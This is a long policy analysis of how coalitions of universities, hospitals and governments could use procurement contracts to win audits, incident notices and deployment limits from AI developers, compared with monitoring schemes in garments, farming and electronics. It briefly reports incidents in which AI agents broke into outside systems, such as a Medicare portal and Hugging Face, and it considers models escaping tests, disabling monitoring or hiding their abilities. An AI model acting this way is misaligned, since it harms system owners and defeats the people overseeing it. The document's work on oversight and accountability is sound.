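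Incidents outside a customer's own systems need a narrower definition, or every customer will receive a stream of reports about other customers' problems. A coalition might ask to hear about any model that enters an outside system without permission, escapes a test environment or disables the developer's monitoring. The attack on Hugging Face would have qualified. Members could then decide whether to suspend a product that uses the same model, even though the incident had not affected them.

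A notice to 200 universities can cause harm if it describes a security hole the developer has not yet fixed. The developer could send the essential facts within 72 hours and the technical details after the fix. But a university whose own systems are exposed would need the details immediately.

The disclosure period should start when the developer's staff have good reason to suspect an incident. If it starts only when the company confirms one, a slow investigation delays disclosure. Under either rule, the period never starts if nobody notices anything wrong, so a buyer could also require the developer to monitor its agents' activity and review serious alerts within, say, two days.

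### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister said the breach's direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

Whether a contract could have shortened the delay depends first on who had signed it. A breach can hit an organisation that has never bought anything from the developer and so has no contractual right to a warning. If an Australian education department had a ChatGPT contract, a clause about that department's own data would not have covered a Medicare portal. The contract would have had to protect every government agency, not just the one paying for the service.

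Whether a developer must disclose an incident also depends on how the contract defines one. Many security clauses cover only data that a customer puts into the vendor's product. An agent that reaches a government website from outside does not access that data, so a standard clause might not have required the developer to notify the customer. A clause covering any unauthorised entry by the developer's models into a customer's systems would have applied.

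If the government had had such a clause with a 72-hour deadline, it should have heard about the breach in June, provided OpenAI had good reason to suspect it then. The agency could then have closed the route the agent used, checked its logs for other intruders and told any affected patients. If OpenAI did not notice until later, only a duty to review its logs could have led to an earlier warning, though neither clause would have prevented the breach.

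Under the wider definition, a coalition of hospitals outside Australia whose contract with OpenAI included the clause would also have learned that one of the company's agents had broken into a health system's portal. Those hospitals might have checked their own portals or told the Australians, and OpenAI would probably not have been able to keep the matter private. This makes the clause more useful, but it also gives developers a strong reason to refuse it.

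### Reporting duties already in law

California, New York and the EU have passed laws requiring AI developers to report serious incidents. These laws are useful models for a contract because large developers will need staff and procedures to comply with them anyway.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
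| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | State officials | 72 hours | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations |
| The EU's AI Act | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A developer that follows the EU's voluntary code of practice must send a first report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure within two days, of a serious cybersecurity breach within five, of a death within ten, and of other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen.

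Officials can fine a developer that reports late, but customers have no right to receive the reports and cannot sue over a late one. The definitions of a reportable incident may also be too narrow for customers. California's law mainly covers incidents that involve death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach might not have qualified because its direct effects were minor.

A coalition could start by asking for copies of whatever the developer sends to regulators, on the same day and with security details removed. This would add very little work for the developer, because it has to write the report anyway. Buyers would still need their own clause for incidents too small to be reported to regulators.

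### Limits on deployment

A buyer has the most control over the product it receives, and can refuse to switch on a feature. Developers already impose similar limits on their customers. OpenAI's *Service Terms* forbid hospitals from using ChatGPT for Healthcare to analyse medical images, and tell them not to rely primarily on its output when making decisions about a patient.

Controlling a change of model is somewhat harder. Suppose the hospital tests its note-drafting tool on 1,000 old cases and finds four invented diagnoses. The contract could let the vendor change the model only if the new one does no worse on the same cases. The vendor would have to give 60 days' notice, supply the new model for testing and keep the old one running in the meantime. If the developer is about to withdraw the old model, the vendor may be unable to comply, so the hospital also needs the right to leave without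 paying for the rest of the contract.

If the old model has a serious security hole, waiting can be more dangerous than updating, so the vendor should be able to replace the model immediately and let the hospital test the replacement afterwards. The clause has to define such an emergency, or the vendor could describe any update as a security fix.

Restrictions on what the developer releases to others are harder to win and harder to check. A hospital can see which model drafts its notes, but not which models the developer's engineers run. Evaluators who can see those models may be unable to tell the public about them, as Transluce's agreement with OpenAI shows.

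Enforcement would be difficult even if the developer agreed. A university that discovered an improper release would probably have lost no money, so it would have nothing to claim in damages. It could ask a court or arbitrator to order the developer to withdraw the model, but by then millions of people might be using it.

A more practical term would let members leave the contract if the developer releases any model before completing the safety tests in its own published policy. Apollo is examining how OpenAI's models behave during internal use, so an auditor could also supply evidence about unreleased models. The developer could still release the untested model if it were willing to lose the customers.

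### Remedies and how they fail

#### Damages and fixed payments

Damages normally compensate a buyer for its own loss. If an escaped agent does $20 million of damage to an unrelated company, a university that buys the same model usually has no loss to claim for. The injured company cannot sue under the university's contract either, because OpenAI's 2025 agreement expressly excluded claims by outsiders. If the buyer does suffer a large loss, the 12-month cap may leave most of it unpaid.

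Fixed payments avoid arguments about how much the buyer lost. A contract might require $1,000 for each day that an incident notice is late. California law governs both developers' standard contracts with American customers, and California courts will generally uphold such a payment between businesses unless it was unreasonable when they made the contract. A university could base the figure on the cost of its security staff searching for a problem the developer hasn't yet reported. A figure based on the damage AI might do to the world would be much harder to defend.

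Withholding fees is simpler still, because the buyer keeps money it already has. If each of the 200 universities held back 10% of its annual fee until the audit report arrived, together they would withhold $10 million, more than the $6 million cost of the audit in the pooling example. A single university could hold back only $50,000, so the coalition strengthens both the original demand and the remedy.

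#### Suspension and termination

A buyer can suspend a product while the developer investigates a failure, but its staff lose the service in the meantime. The developer loses revenue immediately if it charges by usage. With a flat subscription, the buyer keeps paying unless the contract also pauses its fees.

Termination hurts both sides more. A right to cancel over safety adds nothing by itself for customers on Anthropic's standard terms, who can already leave whenever they like, but it matters for an institution tied to a multi-year contract. For the right to be worth using, the contract should also provide a refund of prepaid fees, release from any minimum spend and several months of continued service at the old price.

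Standard termination clauses may also let a developer avoid termination after disclosing an incident late. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer could terminate for a serious breach only if OpenAI failed to correct it within 30 days of a complaint. A developer could therefore conceal an incident for three months, disclose it after the customer complained and argue that it had corrected the breach. Buyers need the contract to state that late disclosure does not cure a missed deadline.

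#### Arbitration and court orders

Both developers send most disputes to arbitration after a period of informal talks, which is 45 days at Anthropic and 60 days at OpenAI. That is far too slow for a hospital that must decide the same day whether to switch off a tool. Arbitration hearings are also usually private, so other customers may never learn of a breach.

The dispute rules also make it hard for buyers to act together. Anthropic's customers give up the right to join a class action. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, each customer had to bring its own claim, although similar claims by 25 or more customers with the same lawyers could be grouped into batches of up to 50. Two hundred universities would have needed at least four arbitrations, which could have reached different decisions. A coalition's contract should let one representative bring a single claim for all its members.

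An arbitrator or court can also order a developer to do what it promised. This works best for simple duties, such as handing over a finished audit report, because few judges would want to supervise how a developer trains its next model.

### When the seller is not the developer

Customers that buy through a cloud company can still have a contract with the developer. Under terms from Anthropic (2024), customers that used Claude through Google's cloud contracted directly with Anthropic. Government customers that buy through a reseller can also accept an agreement with OpenAI itself.

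The customer still has to check who signed its safety clause. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, customers who bought through a reseller signed their order forms with the reseller, but the protection against later changes applied only to order forms that OpenAI had signed. A university could have negotiated a good clause with the reseller without OpenAI ever agreeing to it.

When a hospital buys patient-record software that includes a model, a flow-down clause has to divide the reporting time between the developer and the software firm. If the developer has 72 hours to tell the software firm, and the firm has another 72 to tell the hospital, the warning can take six days. Giving each of them 36 hours would bring the total back to three days. The software firm also needs permission to pass the warning on, because the warning may count as the developer's confidential information.

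The hospital could sue the developer itself only if the developer accepted hospitals as beneficiaries of its contract with that firm, or signed a short agreement with them directly. Builders' subcontractors often sign such direct agreements with a building's future owner. One agreement could cover every hospital in a coalition, which would be far less work for the developer than negotiating with each.

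### The EU model clauses

Public buyers in Europe can start from the updated *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, which the European Commission's community of public buyers published in March 2025. Their use is voluntary. The clauses come in a full version for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter one for other systems.

The full version follows the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. The supplier must provide information showing that it complies, and must cooperate with an audit by the public body or someone acting for it. If the system does not meet the clauses, the supplier must correct it and tell the public body.

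The parties fill in annexes on matters such as the system's intended purpose and accuracy, and much of the protection depends on what they write there. A hospital gains almost nothing by entering "high accuracy", whereas "no more than four invented diagnoses in the 1,000 agreed test cases" creates a duty that both sides can check.

The clauses would give the hospital a good basis for auditing its note-drafting tool and correcting the tool's faults. They would help less with an incident in the developer's laboratory, because they concern the system the public body is buying. They also leave liability, payment and the applicable law to the main contract, so a buyer that attached them to standard terms with a 12-month liability cap would still be subject to that cap.

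### An illustrative clause

A coalition could add the missing duties and remedies in a short schedule to a contract that the developer signs:

> 1. At least once every 12 months, the Developer will give an Assessor named in Annex A the access listed in Annex B, including access to unreleased models.
>
> 2. The Developer may review the Assessor's report for 30 days and redact trade secrets and details that would create a security risk. The Assessor will then send the report to every Member, with a list of refused requests and a statement of whether any refusal or redaction prevented it from reaching or explaining a conclusion.
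>
> 3. The Developer will notify every Member within 72 hours after its staff have reasonable grounds to believe that any of its models has entered a computer system without the owner's permission. It will immediately give any affected Member the details needed to protect its systems.
>
> 4. Each Member may deduct 10% of its fees for any period in which the Developer is late under paragraphs 1 to 3, or in which an obstacle reported by the Assessor remains. After 60 days, a Member may terminate without charge, recover prepaid fees and continue the service at the same price for up to six months. Late performance does not cancel these rights.
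>
> 5. This schedule overrides the Developer's standard terms, including limits on liability and later changes to those terms.

The 200 universities could together deduct $10 million if the developer missed a whole year's audit, but only about $2.5 million, or $12,500 each, if it concealed an incident for three months. A developer that expected the publicity to do more damage than that might still stay silent, so the coalition might want a higher rate for late notices. The developer would probably try to remove unreleased models from paragraphs 1 and 3, and the contract would then not cover escapes from testing.

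## Independent inspection won by buyers in clothing, farming and electronics

AI developers would most resist clauses about their own conduct, such as how they test unreleased models. Buyers in other industries have won clauses governing their suppliers' conduct, and inspectors acting for them now enter factories and farms the buyers do not own. For universities, the closest precedent is the system they use to police the makers of college sweatshirts.

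### University clothing codes and Russell Athletic

American universities let companies print university names and logos on clothing in return for a royalty. The licences include codes of conduct requiring the makers to respect workers' rights, including the right to form a union. The Worker Rights Consortium (WRC), a monitoring organisation with many affiliated universities, investigates factories and reports what it finds. It cannot punish companies that break a code, but each university can end its own licence with them.

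The universities are selling the use of their names rather than buying goods, so they lose little money by ending a licence. Purdue University expected just under $1 million from all its licences in one year. A company that loses its Purdue licence cannot replace it, because only Purdue can license the Purdue logo.

Russell Athletic, a brand owned by Fruit of the Loom, was one of the largest makers of college clothing. In 2007 the Worker Rights Consortium (WRC) found that two of Russell's factories in Choloma, Honduras, had illegally fired workers for forming unions. After universities took up the matter, Russell offered 145 workers their jobs back and about $150,000 in back pay, according to WRC's *Factory* (2009). Russell closed one of the two factories in March 2008. WRC found no persuasive evidence that the union was the reason, which suggests that it did not presume every closure was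 retaliation.

In October 2008 Russell announced that it would close the other factory, Jerzees de Honduras, and lay off its 1,200 workers. Negotiations with the union had reached an impasse days earlier. The WRC concluded in November that hostility to the union was a significant part of the motive.

The company gave economic reasons for the closure. The trade publication SGB took its side, accusing student activists of ignoring a report that attributed the closure to economics. That report came from the Fair Labor Association, a monitoring body that includes clothing brands. But according to the *FLA Report on Russell Case* by the Worker Rights Consortium (WRC), the association's own investigator had agreed with the WRC about the union. He also concluded that an earlier inquiry for the association used severely flawed methods and ignored vital evidence.

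The University of Miami was the first to end its contract, in December 2008. Students brought dismissed workers to speak on campuses, and about 110 universities eventually ended their licences or let them lapse, according to Anner (2022) in *Bargaining for Decent Work and Beyond*. About a dozen of these were in Britain and Canada, which may be why Zagier (2009) put the number at nearly 100 in *Russell shifts course on Honduran union workers*.

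Russell settled on 14 November 2009, 13 months after it announced the closure. It agreed to open a new factory called Jerzees Nuevo Día, compensate all the former workers and offer them jobs, and recognise their union. It also agreed to stay neutral if workers organised at its other Honduran plants, and to let union representatives in. An ombudsman would oversee the agreement, with mediation where necessary (terms listed in Nova 2009, *WRC Update*).

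The settlement held for about 15 years. The new factory opened in January 2010, workers unionised most of the company's other Honduran plants, and other employers followed. By the end of 2021, union contracts covered 44% of the country's garment workers. Anner surveyed 387 workers in Honduran export factories and found that those with a union contract earned 7% more on average than those whose factories had only company inspection programmes. However, trade unionists helped design and conduct the survey, and the two groups of factories may have differed in other ways.

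Fruit of the Loom started closing its unionised garment factories in 2016. It shut Jerzees Nuevo Día in April 2025, and by December it had closed its last three unionised plants in Honduras and laid off about 4,000 people, according to the Maquila Solidarity Network's *Factory closures in Central America devastate garment workers and unions*. The company calls the closures restructuring. The only sewing plant it had not marked for closure was the only one without a union, according to an article published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

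The Worker Rights Consortium's *A Leading Garment Brand Exits the High Road* (2025) acknowledges that the consortium has not examined whether the unions were a factor in the company's withdrawal. Other clothing companies also left Honduras or went bankrupt in these years, so the industry's troubles may explain much of it. The universities had made the company accept unions in its factories but could not make it keep the factories. An AI developer could likewise honour an audit clause for years and then stop selling to the universities that had demanded it.

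### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 garment workers. Labour groups had already proposed a binding safety agreement to clothing brands. Gap had refused to sign it six months before the collapse and chose factory monitoring under its own control, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign, which took part in the talks. After the collapse, 40 brands signed a binding agreement called the Accord. By July 2015, 220 had signed, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

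The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) was an agreement between clothing brands and trade unions, which the factories did not sign. It required each brand to make its supplier factories accept inspections and complete repairs on schedule, and to stop buying from any factory that still refused after warnings. In return, brands had to help make the repairs affordable and keep up their orders from their main suppliers for at least two years, as long as the business remained viable.

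A committee appointed an independent chief inspector and could not interfere with the inspector's work without clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. The committee had equal numbers of union and company members, and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. The brands paid for the programme in proportion to how much they produced in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. The inspector had two weeks to send a report to the factory, its workers' representatives and the brands, and no more than six weeks to publish it.

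#### When brands broke the rules

A union that thought a brand had broken its promises could complain to the committee, which had 21 days to decide. Either side could then take the dispute to binding arbitration, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the result.

Two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, brought cases against two brands in July and October 2016. They argued that the brands had neither made factories fix hazards in time nor ensured that the factories could afford the repairs. An arbitration tribunal ruled in September 2017 that it could hear the claims, but both brands settled before a full hearing, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). The settlements came 17 and 15 months after the unions filed.

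The brands paid more than $2.3 million, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018). The second settlement included $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories, or at most about $13,000 per factory. The tribunal kept the brands' names secret, so they avoided most of the bad publicity.

A coalition of AI buyers could copy this design to keep its members committed. Each university could promise an outside body, such as a staff union, that it will not renew with a developer that refuses an audit. If a university accepted a private discount and renewed anyway, the union could take the university to arbitration. The developer would have more reason to believe the coalition's threat. But universities would have to give up some of their freedom in advance, and most of the clothing brands did that only after a disaster.

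#### What the inspections achieved

By March 2022, factories had made 92% of the repairs required by their first inspections, according to the International Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2022). Brands in the Accord could no longer buy from 204 factories that had failed to make their workplaces safe. Despite the high repair rate, 1,009 of the 1,392 factories covered still lacked a fire alarm system that inspectors had verified as meeting the standard, nearly nine years after Rana Plaza.

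By the end of June 2026, inspectors had found 156,325 hazards in 1,773 factories and verified repairs to 81% of them, according to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). Because the programme has added factories and changed how it calculates progress, the 81% figure does not necessarily mean that safety has got worse since 2022. The figures also do not compare these factories with others outside the programme, so they cannot show how many repairs the owners would have made anyway.

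Inspectors found 60,413 of the hazards on follow-up visits. A single inspection of each factory would therefore have left out more than a third of the known hazards. AI models change much more often than buildings, so a single audit of a developer would go out of date even sooner.

Factory owners had no seat on the original committee, but their resistance eventually gained them a share of control. Just Style reported that the Accord needed a deal with the manufacturers' association to keep working through a 281-day transition. In June 2020 the RMG Sustainability Council, which brands, unions and manufacturers govern jointly, took over the inspections. Suppliers now help run the body that inspects them, although the brands still have binding duties to the unions. The agreement has kept growing, and 300 brands had signed it by September 2026 (International Accord (2026)).

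### The Fair Food Program

The Fair Food Program began with the Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organisation in Florida. In 2001 the coalition started a campaign to make food companies take responsibility for conditions on their suppliers' farms. By 2010 it had binding agreements with nearly a dozen companies, but tomato growers held out until late that year. Fourteen buyers now take part, including McDonald's, Subway, Whole Foods and Walmart. Growers of more than 90% of Florida's tomatoes have agreed to the program's code of conduct, according to the Fair Food Program (2022).

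As in Bangladesh, the buyers sign contracts with the workers' side. The buyers pay a premium, which growers pass on to workers as a bonus, and must stop buying from any farm the program suspends. The Fair Food Standards Council inspects the farms. Its auditors interview at least half the workers present and examine payroll records, and its investigators answer a complaint line at all hours.

Most farms that break the code get a chance to fix the problem. A farm that fails to fix it may go on probation and then lose its buyers until it passes another audit. For the worst abuses, such as forced labour, the council can skip the earlier steps.

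The Fair Food Standards Council's *2024 State of the Program Report* (2025) records 29 probations and eight suspensions over 13 growing seasons. The council has never suspended the same grower twice and has not suspended any since 2019. On average, growers scored 54 out of 100 for compliance when they joined, 83 after two seasons and 91 after ten.

These scores are the council's assessment of its own programme. They may also exaggerate the improvement, because the later averages exclude growers that have left. The council attributes the lack of recent suspensions to growers' fear of losing buyers, but a more lenient inspector would produce the same result.

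The council publishes figures that reflect badly on the programme. In one season, the share of growers that followed the rules on injuries and illness, or quickly fixed minor lapses, fell from 94% to 59%, partly because new growers had joined. Investigators resolved 73% of complaints within two weeks in 2013–14 but only 44% in 2023–24.

### Electronics Watch and the Cal-Comp factories

Public bodies that buy computer equipment are often several contracts away from the factory. A university may buy a printer from a reseller that got it from HP, which bought it from a manufacturer in Thailand. Electronics Watch, founded in 2015, coordinates factory monitoring for more than 1,500 public buyers in Europe and Australia, according to its *Our 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Workers' groups and other local organisations do the monitoring.

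Electronics Watch (2025) reports that 36 factories and eight mines were monitored in 2024, but that only 40 public authorities joined a working group or collective action. Resellers supplied 62% of the factory data that members received. This is encouraging for hospitals that buy AI through another vendor, because it shows that an intermediary can pass on information about its suppliers. However, getting an inspector into a factory is much harder than telling a customer where it is.

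Cal-Comp, a manufacturer in Thailand, supplied printers and disk drives to brands including HP. In November 2016 Electronics Watch reported that migrants from Myanmar had paid recruiters the equivalent of 30 to 90 days' wages to work there. Many had borrowed the money, and their debts put them at risk of forced labour. Electronics Watch sent its findings to the brands three times, and its members raised the matter with their own suppliers. It published a report in February 2019, and that November Cal-Comp agreed to repay the fees.

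According to Electronics Watch's *Cal-Comp* (2020), 10,570 workers received full compensation. More than 1,000 others, who worked for a legally separate division, had received nothing three months later. Electronics Watch believes that neither its monitoring nor the brands' pressure on Cal-Comp would have been enough alone.

The brands' own checks had not solved the problem. HP had banned recruitment fees in June 2015 and found them at Cal-Comp that September, more than a year before Electronics Watch's first report. Cal-Comp's parent company also belonged to the Responsible Business Alliance, an industry organisation (Electronics Watch).

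Recruiters had pressed workers to lie to auditors, warning that if the truth came out, the brands would withdraw their orders and workers might lose overtime or their jobs. Monitors from a migrant workers' organisation met the workers outside the factory and could gradually win their trust, so they got a fuller account of the fees workers had paid. But HP already knew about the fees in 2015, so better detection alone would not have been enough.

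### Whether a disaster or campaign could move AI buyers

These buyers acted after a disaster or under pressure from campaigners. Clothing brands signed an agreement within weeks of the Rana Plaza collapse, while the Florida farmworkers campaigned for nine years before the growers gave in. AI incidents have not yet had a similar effect. California's public buyers signed with OpenAI even after the attack on Hugging Face.

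Students could easily see their connection to Russell because its clothes carried their university's name. The connection between a ChatGPT subscription and an attack on another company is much less obvious. A leak of the university's own records would probably provoke a stronger reaction, but students might then demand better data protection and show little interest in models OpenAI had not released.

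### Finding an independent inspector

The Accord's inspectors worked for a programme that the brands funded, so a factory could not threaten to stop paying them. AI buyers could arrange this fairly easily, since METR and Transluce already take no payment from the developers they assess. Expertise is harder to find, because few people can tell whether an advanced model is concealing what it can do, while many engineers can check a fire exit. These few experts also need developers to keep giving them access, which might make them reluctant to report a breach if doing so would drive away a developer's customers.

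Inspectors would have far fewer places to visit in AI than in clothing. The Bangladesh programme covers 1,773 factories, while a coalition of AI buyers could cover most of the leading American models by inspecting three or four companies. One expert team at each company might be enough, and hundreds of buyers could share the findings.

Inspectors in these industries also depend on workers to tell them what happens between inspections. The Accord and the Fair Food Program both have complaint systems for workers. OpenAI has more restrictive rules on when Apollo may talk to OpenAI staff. A contract could give an AI developer's staff a confidential line to the inspector and forbid the developer to punish anyone who uses it. An engineer may know that a team skipped a safety test, but no employee can report a dangerous model ability that nobody has noticed.

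### Making the penalty automatic

The universities decided one by one whether to drop Russell Athletic, and each could wait to see what the others did. Under the Fair Food Program, every participating buyer has to stop purchasing from a farm once the Fair Food Standards Council suspends it. An AI coalition could adopt the same rule if antitrust law allowed it.

Such a rule would be harder on AI buyers, because a supermarket can replace one farm's tomatoes much more easily than a university can replace ChatGPT. Members that fear the disruption of switching may press the inspector not to find a breach. Employees may keep quiet for the same reason as the workers at Cal-Comp, who feared they would lose their jobs if they were honest.

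A smaller penalty would be easier to carry out. Members could automatically withhold part of their fees or stop buying new subscriptions, and cancel only if the developer still failed to comply. The Fair Food Program has issued 29 probations and eight suspensions, which suggests buyers need the full penalty much less often than a warning.

Suppliers also gained by cooperating. Food companies give preference to farms in good standing, and the Accord's brands promised two years of orders. Universities could offer several years of business to developers that accept inspections, provided the universities could leave if the developer broke the agreement.

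### When the supplier is stronger than its buyers

Universities usually depend on AI developers more than the developers depend on them, which is the reverse of Walmart's position with a Florida tomato farm. Even California State University's fees equal only about 0.1% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Clothing brands could refuse to buy from 204 factories and still fill their shops, but a university that rejects two or three developers may have no comparable model left.

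The Russell case shows that a company's size does not always protect it from pressure. Fruit of the Loom was the largest private employer in Honduras and belonged to Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, but it could not make clothing with college logos without the colleges' permission. OpenAI does not need those logos to sell ChatGPT. Universities could refuse to let OpenAI use their names in advertising, but it would probably lose far less than Russell did.

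Buyers have a better chance with smaller AI vendors. A large group of hospitals may have more bargaining power than the firm that sells them note-drafting software, and could demand an inspector, a complaint line and automatic penalties.

The hospitals may need help from a much larger customer to get inspectors into the laboratory of the developer whose model the firm uses, as Electronics Watch needed HP and the other brands. If one of Anthropic's five largest customers also sells software to hospitals, the hospitals could refuse to buy it unless that company demands inspections of Anthropic. The company would have to be willing to use its influence, and even then progress could be slow. HP had a policy against recruitment fees and a reputation to protect, but Cal-Comp did not agree to repay its workers in full until four years after HP discovered the fees.

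## Shared questionnaires and template contracts for AI

American public bodies that work together on AI have promised one another far less than the buyers in the Fair Food Program, who must all stop buying from a suspended farm. The public bodies ask vendors the same questions and offer them the same contract clauses, but each decides for itself what to sign and can buy a product regardless of the vendor's answers.

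A shared form makes it cheaper for a vendor to agree to a request but, unlike pooled purchasing, doesn't make it more expensive to refuse. A vendor that refuses to answer one city still risks only that city's business. Suppose a questionnaire takes $5,000 of a vendor's staff time. If 200 cities each write their own, the vendor spends $1 million answering them, but it can answer a shared one for $5,000 and send everyone the same copy. Shared forms should therefore work best for information that a vendor doesn't mind giving once it has prepared it. They put little extra pressure on a vendor that objects to the demand itself, as a developer might object to an inspector.

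### The GovAI Coalition

In 2023, staff in San José, California, asked AI companies how their products handled privacy and data, and the companies were hesitant to answer. Other governments had the same trouble, according to the GovAI Coalition, which San José then set up with them. About 50 agencies attended its first meeting in early November 2023. On 13 March 2024, the coalition published an open letter, a questionnaire called the AI FactSheet, and templates that any agency could copy.

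The GovAI Coalition grew from 140 agencies in late January 2024 (GovAI Coalition (2024)) to more than 850 by August 2025 (GovAI Coalition (2025)). Its members now include more than 3,000 people in over 900 agencies, according to *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews (2026)). In April 2026 San José's council voted unanimously to make the coalition an independent nonprofit, which can seek money from charitable foundations.

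Companies can join too, but they cannot vote, and the coalition keeps them out of activities that may involve procurement so that they are not disqualified from future bids. *The Power of the Collective Purse* (Sharma and Adler, 2024) reports that vendors mostly listen at the open meetings and sometimes comment on proposed requirements. Vendors have a reason to attend because one set of expectations is easier to meet than hundreds. The paper also reports that members struggled to get FactSheets from vendors when each asked alone, and did better once they asked as a group. It gives no figures, but this is what one would expect if the shared form made answering less work.

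Vendors have still joined in much more slowly than agencies. The GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) set a target of 200 completed FactSheets in its registry by March 2025. Five months after that deadline, the registry had just over 50. Some vendors may give FactSheets directly to a city without adding them to the registry, so the total completed is probably higher.

### Which GovAI documents bind a vendor

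The GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems* contains 23 open questions for a vendor to answer about one product. They cover how the vendor trained and tested the system, how well it performs, what biases it has and when it tends to fail. One question is whether the vendor obtained all its training data legally, and another is whether customers can stay on the current model when the vendor updates it. None requires the vendor to say how soon it would tell customers about a security failure, or what happens in the laboratory that trained the underlying model.

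A complete answer to a questionnaire can still leave a buyer unprotected. In the coalition's sample form, an invented company answers that a customer that doesn't want the updated model cannot keep using the system. A hospital that wanted to test each new model before using it would then know to look for another vendor, but it would need a contract term to make a vendor keep the old model running.

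| Document | What the vendor does | When it binds |
|---|---|---|
| AI FactSheet | Answers 23 questions about a product | Only if a contract makes the answers binding |
| Vendor pledge | Promises responsible practices and an up-to-date FactSheet | No stated penalty for breaking it |
| Vendor agreement | Accepts duties on matters such as performance, bias, incident response and auditing | Once an agency attaches it to a signed contract |

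The pledge appeared on an earlier sign-up form for the registry, the GovAI Coalition's *General Vendor Information*. Vendors that took it promised to "proactively share information about our AI systems" with government customers. This promise would fail the first test of an enforceable commitment because it is too general for anyone to say exactly when a vendor had broken it.

The vendor agreement is the only one of the three designed as a contract. It is an addendum of ten provisions that agencies attach to their requests for bids and then to the purchase contract. The working group that drafted it wanted to give agencies "more teeth" on problems specific to AI.

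Once an agency attaches the template contract, all ten provisions bind the vendor. They include a duty to supply a FactSheet and keep it current, so a vendor that lets it go out of date breaches the contract.

However, each agency edits the template to suit itself and may give up a clause to close a deal. If a vendor hid an incident from Long Beach, San Antonio would ordinarily have no claim, even if both cities had attached the same addendum to their contracts.

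The Australian government and the Society for Computers and Law, among others, have also written templates. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* lists several and warns buyers that unrealistic demands on transparency or accuracy can prolong negotiations or make them fail. This is sensible advice for a small city, but it also shows that even a well-drafted template only saves the city's lawyers time and gives the vendor no new reason to sign.

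### What vendors wrote on the form

In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how much buyers learn from the FactSheet. They collected 39 forms that vendors had completed by October 2025, some public and some restricted. Two researchers scored each form from 1 to 3 for how much it revealed, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

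Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for. Sixteen of the 39 forms got the top score for intended use and its limits, while 22 got the lowest score for training data and ten got the middle one. One vendor wrote that it had trained its system on "tens of thousands of images" without saying what they showed. Even vendors that gave better answers rarely explained where the data came from. A company might say, for example, that it had used old permit files from municipalities without naming them.

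The forms were just as unclear about performance. Vendors reported no results on 21 forms, 18 of which mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. Other vendors gave a number that buyers could not interpret. One claimed 90% accuracy "based on internal testing", which could be excellent or poor depending on how hard the test was. No vendor reported results on a publicly available dataset, so a city could not compare two products or repeat a test.

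Several vendors answered the question about performance with sales arguments. One reported that its product cut the time it takes to write a report by 70 to 90%. A police department might want to know that, but it would also want to know how often the reports were wrong.

The scores measure how much a vendor disclosed, not how good its product was, so a safe system could score badly. The sample is small and includes only vendors that chose to submit a form, and these may be more open than the rest or keener to advertise. The researchers worked closely with the coalition and took part in its meetings. This gave them good access but also some stake in its success, although their results are unflattering.

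### Why vendors disclosed so little

The coalition publishes many completed forms in a searchable registry, so a FactSheet may be the first thing a customer reads about a product. Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they wanted to stand out from competitors and get as much exposure as possible. Vendors with those aims have little reason to describe the conditions in which their products fail.

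Vendors also worried about publication. Anything they send to a government may be released through a public records request, and several feared that competitors would read it. One said it would leave its methods off the form because "that's our edge". Small companies without their own lawyers worried the most. This suggests that buyers might learn more from a confidential annex than from a public form, although public bodies can't always promise to keep an annex secret.

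The remaining reason matters most for safety. Many of these companies had built their products on a large developer's model and couldn't answer the questions because they didn't know what was in its training data or how the developer had tested it. Several people suggested adding a standard list of common models for vendors to choose from, since, as one put it, "everyone is using GPT". A list would save time and show a city which developer to ask. But the city would still need an answer from OpenAI, however many small vendors said they didn't know.

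Some buyers did not want technical detail either. One city's finance specialist cared only about whether a product solved the problem. Others wanted the detail but doubted that anyone at their agencies could interpret it. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a vendor has filled in every field, and leave each agency to judge the quality of the answers.

Kuehnert and colleagues still think the form is useful for starting a conversation. A privacy specialist in one city said that a vendor gave an imperfect answer because it trusted the city not to use the answer against it, and the two could then work on the problem together. Even a vague reply can prompt better questions. If a vendor writes that people review its output for bias, the city can ask who reviews it, how often, and what they have found.

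This is a reasonable defence of the form, but it depends on the buyer having time to ask follow-up questions and the vendor wanting to keep talking. A small town may not have the time, and a developer with more customers than it can serve may not care about continuing the conversation. The researchers advise the coalition not to certify products based on FactSheets alone. They recommend adding independent audits, trial runs and a way for governments to share their experience of particular vendors.

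### State contracts and cooperative purchasing

American states often go further than sharing a template. In cooperative purchasing, one state runs the competition and negotiates the contract, and other states and cities can then buy on the same terms without repeating the work. Most cooperative purchasing goes through NASPO ValuePoint, a programme run by the association of state procurement officials. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, cites the Electronic Privacy Information Center's collection of 621 state AI contracts, more than four in five of which came through ValuePoint.

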